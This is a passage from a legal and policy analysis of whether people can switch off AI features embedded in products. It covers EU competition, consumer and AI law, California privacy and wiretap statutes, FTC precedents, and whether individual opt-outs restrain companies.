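Tying law can require a company to offer its product without the unwanted part. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer Windows without its media player, and a court upheld the order three years later. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions, and hardly anyone bought the one without the player. An order to offer WhatsApp without Meta AI could work better, because a switch in the settings would be enough and people wouldn't have to buy a separate version.

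The Italian case soon turned to the exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. People could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia in WhatsApp until the ban took effect in January 2026, as the competition commissioner Teresa Ribera (2026) described in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. After that, only Meta AI was available there.

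In December 2025, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy in Italy while it investigated. It also temporarily barred changes that would "amplify the presence of Meta AI on WhatsApp to the detriment of competitors", according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. This second measure comes closest to what critics of the button want, but it only stops Meta from making the assistant more prominent and leaves the existing button in place. The authority doesn't appear to have issued a final decision on whether adding the button was illegal.

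The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025, also under Article 102 rather than the DMA. Meta changed its policy in March 2026 and let competitors back in for a fee. On 9 June, the Commission found that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban and gave Meta five working days to restore free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It said the market was growing so fast that competitors might suffer irreparable harm before the investigation ended. The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

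The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the arguments the Commission rejected. Meta had argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp to reach people, that their chatbots put technical pressure on its systems, and that the fees gave them meaningful access. The order can last up to three years. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover.

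Meta reasonably objects that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get for free a product that ordinary businesses pay for, which it called "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). However, the order only restores the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, under which all general-purpose assistants had free access. Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May.

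Whoever wins, users won't get a way to remove Meta AI. The order gives rights to companies that make other assistants. It does preserve people's choice of which assistants to use with WhatsApp, as Ribera said, but it doesn't change the app for people who want none.

The Commission's published concerns are about access, but its final decision could still address the button. That would probably require showing that the button's position harms competition, because competition law doesn't treat an unwanted feature as a harm in itself.

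### When an update changes a service

Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, a European consumer law that has applied since 2022, covers unwanted changes to digital services supplied over a period of time, such as a subscription to an office program. It also covers many free services, if people provide personal data beyond what the service needs to work.

The company may change the service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The company must explain the change clearly and can't charge extra for it.

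If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for the customer, the company must also give reasonable notice, for example by email. The customer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later.

Suppose Clara pays €60 a year for a note-taking app. After six months, an update makes the space bar open an AI assistant, as the space bar could in Notion. Clara uses the space bar constantly, so she has a decent argument that the app is now worse to use. If she is right, she can cancel and get back about €30 for the remaining six months.

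The user loses this right if the company lets her keep the app without the change at no additional cost. An off switch for the assistant would probably be enough, if it disables the assistant and doesn't just hide a button. Article 19 therefore gives companies a reason to build an off switch but doesn't require one.

The right is limited. The directive measures the harm objectively, by what is normal for that kind of product, so Clara's dislike of AI doesn't count. A new button in a toolbar would almost certainly be a minor change. If the company doesn't offer a switch, Clara can only leave, which may be hard if she has years of notes in the app. The right adds almost nothing for a free service such as WhatsApp, because people can already leave whenever they like and there is no price to refund.

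Companies can also avoid the ban on extra charges by waiting until a subscription renews. Under Article 19, Microsoft couldn't add Copilot to a European subscription halfway through the year and raise the price for it, but it could do so at renewal, when the customer is in effect agreeing to a new price.

The biggest gap is that Article 19 doesn't cover software sold as part of a phone, television or computer. A separate directive on the sale of goods covers that software, but it has no equivalent right to end the contract over an unwanted update. An LG owner who objected to the Copilot tile would have had to argue that the television no longer matched what the shop had promised, which would be hard to show because the tile was only a shortcut.

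Refusing an update to avoid its AI features is usually unwise, because the user may also miss security fixes. Both directives require sellers to provide security updates, but neither clearly requires them to keep those updates separate from new features. Euroconsumers (2025), a group of consumer organisations, relied on the duty to provide updates when it challenged Microsoft's plan to charge Windows 10 users for them, arguing that an operating system needs continuing patches because threats keep changing.

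### Unfair practices and the Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids companies from influencing people's decisions through misleading statements, leaving out important information, or aggressive pressure. If Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from French customers, as the ACCC alleges it did in Australia, a French regulator could have treated this as a misleading omission. Since 2022, people harmed by an unfair practice have also had a right to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction.

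The directive applies only if the practice is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Renewing a subscription clearly counts, but it's less clear whether leaving an AI button switched on in software already bought does. The Commission's 2021 guidance, which doesn't bind courts, includes decisions to keep using a service or to click on a link.

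Repeated prompts may be the easiest practice to challenge. In 2021 European consumer groups complained that WhatsApp kept pressing people to accept new terms. In 2023 WhatsApp promised regulators that it would let people dismiss such notices and would stop sending them repeatedly. The same reasoning could apply to an app that prompts people to accept an AI feature and offers "maybe later" but never "no", at least if accepting means paying or giving up data.

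The European Commission concluded in 2024 that existing consumer law wasn't dealing well enough with deceptive design, addictive features and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In response, it has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which it put to public consultation in 2025 and planned to propose at the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on the law, so people probably won't be able to rely on it for several years. The Act could require a "no" button or limit repeated prompts, but it is less certain to address AI features that are on by default.

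### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't contain a right to switch AI off. It mostly works like product safety law, with stricter duties for riskier uses.

Article 14 mentions a "stop" button and requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them safely. These include systems that sort job applications or assess whether someone can have a loan. If a bank uses such a system to assess a loan application, the stop function is for the employee the bank has put in charge of the system, and the applicant can't use it.

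Writing tools, search summaries and chatbots in messaging apps are not normally high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them. The duties for organisations that use AI systems also don't apply to people who use them privately.

Article 50 reaches many more consumer products, but it requires disclosure and doesn't give people a choice. Companies must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text in a way that software can detect. Meta can comply by making clear that Meta AI is an AI. Disclosure helps people recognise AI they want to avoid, but they still need a way to switch it off.

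The Act also bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that pressured vulnerable people into dangerous decisions might break this rule, but a button that only uses colour and a sparkle icon to draw attention to an AI feature would not.

Lawmakers had a sensible reason to leave a general right to refuse AI out of the AI Act. The Act defines AI so broadly that the right could have covered spam filters and perhaps the software that steadies a phone's camera. A narrower right to refuse generated text and images would have avoided this problem, but when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, ChatGPT didn't exist and few people had wanted to turn off features that generate them.

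### A required alternative

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each of their recommender systems that doesn't rely on profiling. A recommender system chooses and orders what people see, such as the posts in a feed. Profiling means using personal data to predict things like someone's interests. TikTok and Instagram users in the EU can therefore choose a feed that isn't based on what they have watched before.

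Article 27 also requires platforms that offer several versions to let people switch between them directly and easily. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court under these rules. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but the apps returned to the profiled feed when people closed them or moved to another page. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember the choice, and Meta appealed. The ruling matters for embedded AI because a right to refuse it is likewise worth little if the setting resets and people have to opt out every day.

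The DSA doesn't give people a right to turn off AI summaries. Google can write an AI Overview without using anything it knows about the person searching, and a feed without profiling may still be full of AI-generated posts. Giret (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Now Need to Comply With Stricter DSA Rules* that the Commission extended the stricter DSA duties to ChatGPT in August 2026, when the service passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. But ChatGPT isn't an embedded feature, and a version without AI would make no sense.

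A similar rule for embedded AI could require very large services to offer an easy-to-find version without generated content and to save each user's choice. This would be fairly simple for search, since Google's Web filter already produces such a page and would mainly need to let people keep it on. WhatsApp would only have to hide its AI button for users who chose that version.

A rule letting people switch off AI features would be harder to draft than Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. European law has no equally settled definition of an AI feature that people should be able to refuse. Lawmakers could follow Firefox and cover functions that generate text or images but not those that rank or classify, though some products would fall in between. Live translation, for instance, generates text, but a company might reasonably want to keep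 it on for people who can't read the page without it. The rule would also not cover smaller companies if it used the DSA's threshold. That seems acceptable, because it is usually easier to stop using a small company's app than to give up Google or WhatsApp.

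## United States law: settings that must stay off, deception and wiretap claims

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, and no American law gives people the DMA's right to uninstall software. Someone in Ohio who wants Copilot out of Word can use only the switches Microsoft chooses to provide. American law is more useful when a company turns a feature back on after the user has refused it, misleads people about what a switch does, or reads their messages without permission.

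California has gone furthest with AB 2561, which from 1 January 2027 will prohibit companies from undoing a user's privacy settings without the user's consent.

### How AB 2561 lost its rule on defaults

Avelino Valencia, a Democrat in the State Assembly, introduced a much stronger bill on 20 February 2026. It would have required operating systems and apps to start every user on the most protective privacy setting they offered. Many AI features process personal information and have an off switch, so this rule could have made them opt-in.

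Supporters of the rule had AI features in mind. The Consumer Federation of California complained that companies were adding AI tools to email, search and social media and "automatically opting" people in, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But the rule covered only settings that a company already offered, so Google, which has no setting that turns off AI Overviews, would have had nothing to change. A company planning a new AI feature might even have decided it was safer not to build an off switch.

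TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology companies, opposed the bill in a letter that the California Chamber of Commerce and another industry group also signed. Its main objection was that people disagree about which setting is the most private. To block phishing and malware, a company may have to look at more of what its users do, which some people will see as surveillance and others as protection from data thieves. Chrome's scam detection shows that the difficulty is real, at least for a feature that sends data to the company.

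TechNet also argued that AI assistants depend on context and continuous monitoring, and that asking for consent could delay new safeguards against fraud or self-harm. This worry is sensible for an assistant that someone already uses, but it doesn't justify turning one on in the first place, since an assistant that is off doesn't need the safeguards.

In April Valencia agreed to drop the rule on defaults and keep only the ban on undoing people's choices. The industry groups did not object to the narrower bill. Nobody voted against the bill at any stage, and it passed its final votes on 26 August by 40 to 0 in the Senate and 79 to 0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2561* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September.

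Descriptions of the original bill still circulate. The bill-tracking site GovBuddy listed the rule on defaults among the bill's effects on 4 September, more than four months after the Assembly removed it. Anyone who relies on such a summary will wrongly expect the law to require AI features in California to be off by default in January.

### Which AI switches the law protects

The April amendments also narrowed the definition of a privacy setting. The original definition covered any option in an app that governed the use of personal information. The final version also requires the option to be in a privacy menu or a "similarly labeled menu", according to *California’s 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026) by Sourcepoint, which sells software that companies use to manage consent.

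A switch in a menu named "AI features" may therefore fall outside the law, even if it controls whether an assistant reads someone's email. The table applies the definition to existing settings.

| Setting | Where the user finds it | Does it govern personal information? | Does AB 2561 protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Save snapshots" for Recall | Windows privacy settings | Yes | Probably |
| "Text and image generation" in Windows | "Privacy & security" | Usually | Probably |
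| iPhone Analytics | iPhone privacy settings | Yes | Probably |
| Main switch for Apple Intelligence | A page for Apple Intelligence | Yes | Doubtful |
| Copilot in Word | A page named Copilot | Yes | Doubtful |
| "Block AI enhancements" in Firefox | A page of AI controls | For some features | Doubtful |

A court might read "similarly labeled" generously, because the law is meant to make people's choices last. But "Copilot" doesn't resemble "privacy" in any ordinary sense, and lawmakers must have meant the extra words to exclude something. Oddly, two switches that do the same job can then have different protection depending on the name of the page they're on. The original definition, which depended on what a setting does, would have been better.

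The law also protects only what Sourcepoint calls a user's "affirmative configuration" of a setting, which seems to mean a choice the user made. Suppose an email app has an AI summary tool that is off by default. Dana turns the tool on in the privacy menu and later turns it off. Eli never opens the menu. If an update turns the tool on for both of them, the company has undone Dana's choice but arguably not Eli's. A new AI feature has no earlier setting to undo, so the company can still ship it switched on.

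The rule on consent is stricter. AB 2561 uses the definition in the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's main privacy law, under which accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up or agreeing because of deceptive design doesn't count as consent. A company therefore couldn't reset Dana's choice by mentioning the reset in the terms for an update. It could ask her again, though, and Sourcepoint's account of the law includes no limit on how often. By contrast, the CCPA requires a business to wait at least 12 months before asking someone who has opted out of the sale of their data to reconsider.

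AB 2561 has exceptions for state and federal law, court orders and subpoenas, none of which should matter much for a writing assistant. It also lets companies discontinue a service or stop offering a privacy option, as long as the change maintains or increases users' protection.

Amazon's withdrawal of an Echo privacy setting in March 2025 would have tested that condition. The setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", was in the Alexa app's privacy menu, and people had deliberately turned it on. Withdrawing it sent their recordings to Amazon, which clearly reduced their protection. Under AB 2561, Amazon would probably have needed each Californian owner's consent. It is less clear what Amazon would have had to do for owners who refused, since the law doesn't obviously require a company to run an old system forever.

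### Who can enforce AB 2561

AB 2561 has no penalty or enforcement procedure of its own. It is also separate from the CCPA, so the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the CCPA, cannot enforce it. The separation does help users in one way, because AB 2561 applies to small developers, while the CCPA covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue.

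The most likely means of enforcement is California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state attorney general and local prosecutors sue businesses for breaking other laws. They can seek court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The attorney general has used it to enforce California's older law on website privacy policies, which also lacks its own penalties.

Private individuals can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. Someone whose phone turned an AI summary back on has usually lost neither. A customer who paid extra for a device because of a privacy setting might have a better claim.

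The law's effect therefore depends heavily on whether prosecutors pursue violations. A reset that affected ten thousand Californians could in theory cost a company $25 million, enough to make most companies test their updates more carefully. But prosecutors have to find out about the reset first, and the people affected may not notice it. Sourcepoint advises companies to check whether any update, migration or experiment resets privacy settings. If many companies follow that advice, the law will prevent some resets even without a lawsuit.

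### Opt-out signals, important decisions and human agents

Several other Californian rules seem to stop short of letting people refuse embedded AI. One is AB 566, which Newsom signed in October 2025 and which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires browsers to include an easily found setting that sends an opt-out preference signal, an instruction to every site the user visits not to sell or share their data.

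Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2024 that also covered mobile operating systems. He objected to imposing a requirement on their developers, as Kelley Drye's *Newsom Signs Trio of New Privacy Laws with Potentially Big Implications* explains. An early version of AB 566 also covered mobile systems but would have given them extra time to comply, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 566*. The final law leaves them out. The law covers browsers on televisions and in cars, but Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* notes that it doesn't cover the devices themselves.

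The signal may help people outside California, because browser makers are unlikely to build a separate version for one state. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) expects it to make protecting data easier for consumers nationwide. But the signal won't turn off AI features. The law, as quoted in GovBuddy's *AB 566*, defines it as communicating a choice to opt out of "the sale and sharing" of personal information. In the CCPA, "sharing" means passing data to another company for targeted advertising. When Gemini summarises a Gmail message, Google uses data it already holds, so it neither sells nor shares the data in this sense.

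AB 566 doesn't require the signal to be on by default either. TechNet wrote in its letter on AB 2561 that negotiators had deliberately avoided requiring that, and that its members had dropped their opposition to AB 566 partly for that reason. Newsom has signed two privacy laws in two years that leave the default to the company.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions give people a right to opt out of some uses of AI, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in a significant decision about someone's finances, housing, education, employment or healthcare. For example, a tenant may be able to refuse a landlord's automated screening, but can't use these rules to refuse an AI Overview, because a search summary isn't a significant decision about the tenant.

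AB 1609 will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let customers request a human agent through their websites during business hours. The businesses must try to connect the customer within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). They must also tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot.

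Like the DSA's rule on recommender systems, AB 1609 lets a company keep its AI but requires it to offer an alternative. Microsoft and Google earn far more than $500 million, so their customers should be able to avoid a support chatbot. Those customers will still have no right to remove Copilot or Gemini from the product they are asking about.

California is more willing to regulate defaults for children. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that Newsom also signed SB 1119, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to provide some parental controls and either establish users' ages or apply child protections by default. An earlier California law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a person's social needs through human-like conversation. Snapchat's assistant might fit that definition, but a grammar tool in Word almost certainly wouldn't.

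### What the CCPA offers people whose email an AI reads

The CCPA itself may help a little more than these newer laws. It treats the contents of email and text messages as sensitive information, unless the business is the intended recipient, and lets people tell a business to limit its use of such information. The business may then use it only for certain purposes, mainly to provide the service an average customer would expect.

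A Gmail user could argue that the average customer expects an email service to deliver mail and block spam, but not to prepare AI summaries. Google would reply that people now expect summaries too, an argument that gets stronger as more email services include them. Google might also avoid the question, because the right applies only if a business uses the information to infer characteristics about the person.

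A change to the CCPA could help bystanders. Californians can currently ask a business to delete only the information it has collected from them. From 1 January 2027, SB 923, which Newsom also signed, will extend this right to information the business collected about them from other sources.

In the European example, Anna's message ended up in Ben's assistant. She could use this right if she lived in California and the assistant sent her message to a company's servers. The old rule wouldn't have covered the message, because the company collected it from Ben. She would still have to find out which assistant Ben uses, and the company could refuse her request if it needed the message to provide Ben's service. She would have no claim over a copy that stayed on Ben's laptop, because Ben isn't a business.

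### Deception and unfairness under federal law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy and can act against companies in every state. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the agency applies separate tests for unfairness and deception.

A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone. If Google's old promise that Chrome's local models sent it no data had been false, the FTC would have had a plausible deception case. It would also have a plausible case against a company whose switch labelled "off" only hid a button while the AI kept reading the user's files.

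In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over federal allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings and failed to delete data fully when parents asked. The case concerned a control that allegedly did less than Amazon had promised. Turning an AI feature on by default isn't deceptive in itself, especially if the company announces it clearly.

To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Small harms to many people can add up to substantial injury, but an unwanted toolbar button probably isn't enough.

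Because of the requirement about avoidable harm, a company that provides an off switch can argue that anyone who disliked the feature could have turned it off. This argument is weaker if the switch is five menus down, and it fails if people don't know the feature exists. The FTC has a stronger case against a company that silently turns a feature back on than against one that sets an unpopular default, because people who have already turned a feature off have little reason to check it again.

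The FTC's 2017 case against the television maker Vizio is the closest precedent. Vizio's televisions recorded what people watched, second by second, and the company sold the data. Tracking was on by default, and Vizio had added it to some older sets through a software update. The setting that controlled it was called "Smart Interactivity", and its description mentioned programme suggestions but not tracking. Vizio paid $2.2 million and had to get people's clear consent before collecting such data again.

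The Vizio case resembles that of many AI features, which also arrive through updates and have vague names. The biggest difference is that Vizio sold viewing histories to other companies. Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting chair, supported the settlement but questioned whether this kind of tracking caused substantial injury. Such injury would be harder still to show for an AI that summarises someone's email and gives the summary only to them.

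In February 2024, FTC staff warned companies against quietly changing their terms of service or privacy policies to use people's data in new ways, including to train AI. They said doing this retroactively could be unfair or deceptive. The agency had brought this kind of case 20 years earlier against Gateway Learning, an educational company that promised not to share customers' data and then rewrote its policy to allow it.

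The 2024 warning was about companies breaking earlier promises about data, though people sometimes read it as a rule against adding AI without permission. Microsoft never promised to keep AI out of Word, so adding Copilot didn't break a promise. The warning would apply more clearly to a company that promised to keep a feature off and then turned it on.

Since the warning, the FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over an AI feature that was on by default. It has pursued companies that made false claims about what their AI could do. In September 2025 it reached a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon over allegations that the company had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. That case relied partly on a law about online subscriptions, which could be relevant when a company adds AI to a subscription and raises the price, but wouldn't help someone who wants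 to remove a free assistant.

Individuals can't sue under Section 5, so they depend on the FTC to choose their problem from among thousands. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation. A company that turns an AI feature on without asking therefore has less to fear from the FTC than one that does so after promising the agency it won't.

### The lawsuit over Gemini in Gmail

Private lawsuits over AI features often rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law written with telephone taps in mind. Section 631 prohibits reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved. Section 632 prohibits eavesdropping on or recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

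Anyone whose rights under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) are violated can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, or three times their losses if that is more. A million people with one violation each could claim $5 billion. Companies therefore have much more to fear from CIPA than from a law that only a busy agency can enforce.

In November 2025 a Gmail user filed *Thele v. Google* in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other users. The complaint alleges that Google used to let users choose whether to turn on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, then secretly turned it on for everyone in October 2025. Users could still turn it off, but they had to find the setting first. According to the complaint, turning Gemini on gave Google access to users' entire history of emails and attachments without their consent.

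The case doesn't appear to have reached a final judgment, so these remain allegations. Google has denied changing anyone's Gmail settings. If that is true, the plaintiffs lose their best argument, although they might still argue that people never agreed to Gmail's older smart features.

Even if Google did change the default, the plaintiffs have to show that a wiretap law covers the feature. A person usually can't eavesdrop on a conversation they are part of, so companies that use chatbots on their own websites argue that the customer is talking to them and that the software is just a tool, like a tape recorder. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a 2025 decision about Google software that monitored companies' customer service calls, a federal judge let the claim proceed because Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI. The plaintiffs didn't yet have to show that it had done so.

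Other judges have required more than capability, but the Gmail plaintiffs may not need the capability argument as much, because Google carries users' emails without being a party to the conversation. If Anna emails Ben, Google's better defence is that its software is working for Ben, who asked it to store and organise his mail.

Section 631 may not apply if Gemini reads a message only when Ben opens it and asks for a summary, because the message is no longer in transit. Section 632 doesn't require the message to be in transit, but it covers only confidential conversations. In an earlier case about Google scanning Gmail to choose advertisements, Judge Lucy Koh dismissed the Section 632 claim in 2013 because people know that email leaves a written record the recipient can forward, but she let the Section 631 claim continue.

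In the earlier Gmail case, Koh refused in 2014 to let the plaintiffs sue as a group, because users had seen different notices and news reports, and some might have consented to the scanning. The same problem could affect *Thele*. Few people would bother to sue individually for $5,000, and such claims would threaten Google much less than a group action.

CIPA protects bystanders unusually well because it requires every party's consent. Federal wiretap law generally allows interception if one party agrees, so Ben's consent would be enough. Under CIPA, Anna can object even if Ben consents. People without Gmail accounts made this argument in *Matera v. Google*, a later case about Google scanning messages they had sent to Gmail users. In a settlement that a court approved in 2018, Google agreed to stop scanning email for advertising when it had not yet reached the recipient's inbox.

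If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a company might need permission from everyone in an email thread before its assistant could automatically read the thread. That would make many useful features almost impossible to offer, including some that sort mail for people who can't easily read it. A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by treating an assistant as the recipient's tool if the company can't use the messages for anything else. This would give a legal advantage to companies that use the design Knodel and colleagues recommend for encrypted apps.

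People can also sue when a company ignores their choice. In September 2025 a jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million to users because it had kept collecting data about their use of other companies' apps after they turned off a setting named "Web & App Activity". Google argued that the data wasn't linked to people's identities and that its disclosures were clear, and said it would appeal. The jury decided the case on general privacy rights, not CIPA or AB 2561. Of the American cases here, it is the most encouraging for someone who finds that an AI feature they switched off is still collecting their data.

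### What SB 690 changes

Businesses have complained for years that lawyers use CIPA to sue ordinary websites over routine analytics. Many of these claims rely on Section 638.51, which bans using a "pen register" without a court order. A pen register was originally a device that recorded the numbers someone dialled. Plaintiffs argue that software that records a visitor's internet address is a modern version. Filings under that section rose from about 600 to nearly 4,000 after February 2025, according to *California lawmakers pass SB 690, cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* (Rijo, 2026).

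SB 690, which Newsom signed in September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, only the attorney general, not private individuals, will be able to sue businesses under CIPA over pen registers on websites and in apps. The change will also apply to some existing lawsuits, going back two years, though Sourcepoint points out that the two years run from an "operative date" the law never defines.

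SB 690 doesn't change Sections 631 and 632, so it shouldn't end the Gmail case. The complaint against Google is about an AI reading what people wrote, whereas pen register claims concern who contacted whom. From January, someone suing over an AI that records only the addresses on their messages will have a much weaker case.

Earlier versions of the bill would have changed far more, because they exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from the wiretap and eavesdropping rules. The Assembly removed that exemption in July. Google would surely have argued that running Gemini in Gmail serves such a purpose, and it probably would have been right. The exemption would have taken away Californians' strongest claim against an AI that reads their messages without permission.

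### Proposals for a right to refuse, and attempts to override the states

No state or federal law appears to give Americans a general right to disable AI features in products they already have, and no prominent bill in Congress would create one. Some bills have misleading names, such as the AI CONSENT Act, which two Democratic senators introduced in 2024. It would have required companies to get people's permission before using their data to train AI, but it would not have stopped them from putting an assistant in every app.

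California's first version of AB 2561 may be the closest an American legislature has come, and its main rule didn't mention AI. The bill's fate suggests that lawmakers find it much easier to protect a choice a user has made than to tell companies what the default setting should be. That may be partly because the industry can accept a ban on resetting users' choices, which requires little of a careful company.

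Federal attempts to override state AI laws could still affect some of these protections. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state rules that require changes to AI models' truthful answers.

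The president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance" as states continue to pass their own rules. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a general law overriding those rules.

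AB 2561 is less exposed than most of the laws in this dispute because it applies to any privacy setting, whether or not the app has AI, and the 2025 House proposal had an exception for laws that treat AI like other software. CIPA is even older and more general. AB 1609 and the rules on automated decisions are more exposed because they apply specifically to chatbots and decision-making software.

A federal privacy law would be the greater danger to AB 2561. The American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan bill that stalled in 2024, would have given people nationwide new rights over their data while overriding most state privacy laws. Under a similar law, Californians could gain some rights but lose the ban on silent resets, unless Congress included its own ban.

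## Whether users switching features off restrains the companies that ship them

Neither European nor American law gives people a general right to switch off an embedded AI feature, so most people depend on whatever switch the company provides. Some would say that is enough because people will turn off a bad feature, and the company will notice and improve or drop it. Opting out would then be a distributed check, restraining companies through many separate user decisions without a central authority.

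There is little evidence that users restrain companies by switching AI features off. When companies have backed down over these features, public complaints usually seem to have mattered more than the number of people who switched them off.

### The case for leaving it to users

People want different things from AI. Someone writing in a second language may use Word's rewriting tools all day, while a novelist may find them insulting. A switch lets each have what they want instead of treating them alike, as a ban or a mandatory default would. Gabriel Weinberg makes this argument on behalf of DuckDuckGo, the search engine he founded, in *Yes AI or No AI, that is the question*. He thinks people on both sides, and those in between, deserve a product that gives them the option.

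If users can switch features off, regulators also don't have to judge every one, which they do slowly. The European Commission took about six months to reach its decision on Android assistants, while someone who dislikes the writing tool in Notepad can turn it off immediately.

When users switch a feature off, the company could learn what they think of it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways customers respond when a product gets worse: they can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Customers who leave cost the company money but don't explain what went wrong, while those who complain explain the problem but can be ignored.

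Switching off an AI feature is a mild form of exit, in which the user gives up the feature but keeps the product. This is far easier than replacing an operating system such as Windows, and it shows the company exactly which feature the user rejected, though not why.

Hirschman thought exit could work even if only some customers left. He thought a company benefits from having some alert customers, whose departure warns it, and some inert ones, who give it time to recover. On this view, users who switch features off can restrain a company if there are enough of them, even though most people never open the settings.

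But Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. If the customers who care most leave first, the company loses its most demanding critics, and a monopoly may be glad to see them go. An off switch could have the same effect. The people angriest about Copilot are probably the first to turn it off, and they then have less reason to keep complaining on behalf of everyone else. They are still better off with the switch, but the company may feel less pressure to change the default.

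### The case against

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the legal scholar Daniel Solove criticised a similar idea, that of giving people information and choices about their data and relying on them to protect themselves. According to Kochar and colleagues' summary, he argued that people can't sensibly weigh the costs and benefits of what so many organisations do with their data, and that many harms appear only after companies have combined data over time.

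The number of choices is a problem for embedded AI. At the average rate in the audit by Kochar and colleagues, someone who uses ten products with off switches has about 37 switches to find, not counting the settings for training, memory or human review.

Poor information is a bigger problem for some features than others. Anyone who finds a Copilot button irritating already knows enough to decide whether to remove it. Someone deciding whether an assistant should read their mailbox would have to guess what a company could learn from ten years of messages and what it might later do with what it learned. A low opt-out rate is therefore fairly good evidence that a well-known, easily removed button doesn't bother many people, but poor evidence that a feature is safe for their privacy.

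Even if all users understood their settings perfectly, too few might switch a feature off, because individual choices don't account for the privacy lost by bystanders, who can't switch it off themselves.

If regulators forbid something because many people fail to refuse it, they also take it away from people who would have agreed to it. Solove called this the consent dilemma, and he didn't conclude that regulators should simply decide for people. The dilemma is the main difficulty with making AI features opt-in.

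### From 400 objections to 67 refusals

For opting out to restrain a company, several things have to go right:

- There must be a switch that really turns the feature off.
- People who object must know about it.
- Using it must take little effort.
- The feature must stay off after updates.
- The company must be able to see that people have refused.
- Refusals must cost the company something.

Suppose an app with 1,000 users adds an AI feature that is on by default. The numbers in this example are invented.

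| Step | Share who get this far | People |
|---|---|---|
| Object to the feature | 40% of all users | 400 |
| Know about the switch | 50% of those who object | 200 |
| Try to use it | 60% of those who know | 120 |
| Succeed | 70% of those who try | 84 |
| Still have it off after updates | 80% of those who succeed | 67 |

Only about 67 of the 400 people who object, or 17%, get through all four hurdles, even though none of the individual percentages is especially low. The company sees only those 67 refusals. A manager who sees that 93% of users have kept the feature might honestly believe it is popular.

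Removing just one hurdle would still leave the company unaware of most objections. If updates never reset the setting, the company would see 84 refusals. If everyone who objected knew about the switch, it would see 134, a third of the true number of objectors.

If 400 users want a feature off but only 67 switch it off, the company can't infer the larger number from the smaller one unless it knows how much the difficulty of switching it off deters people. Amazon overlooked this problem when it cited low use to justify withdrawing an Echo privacy setting that most models had never offered.

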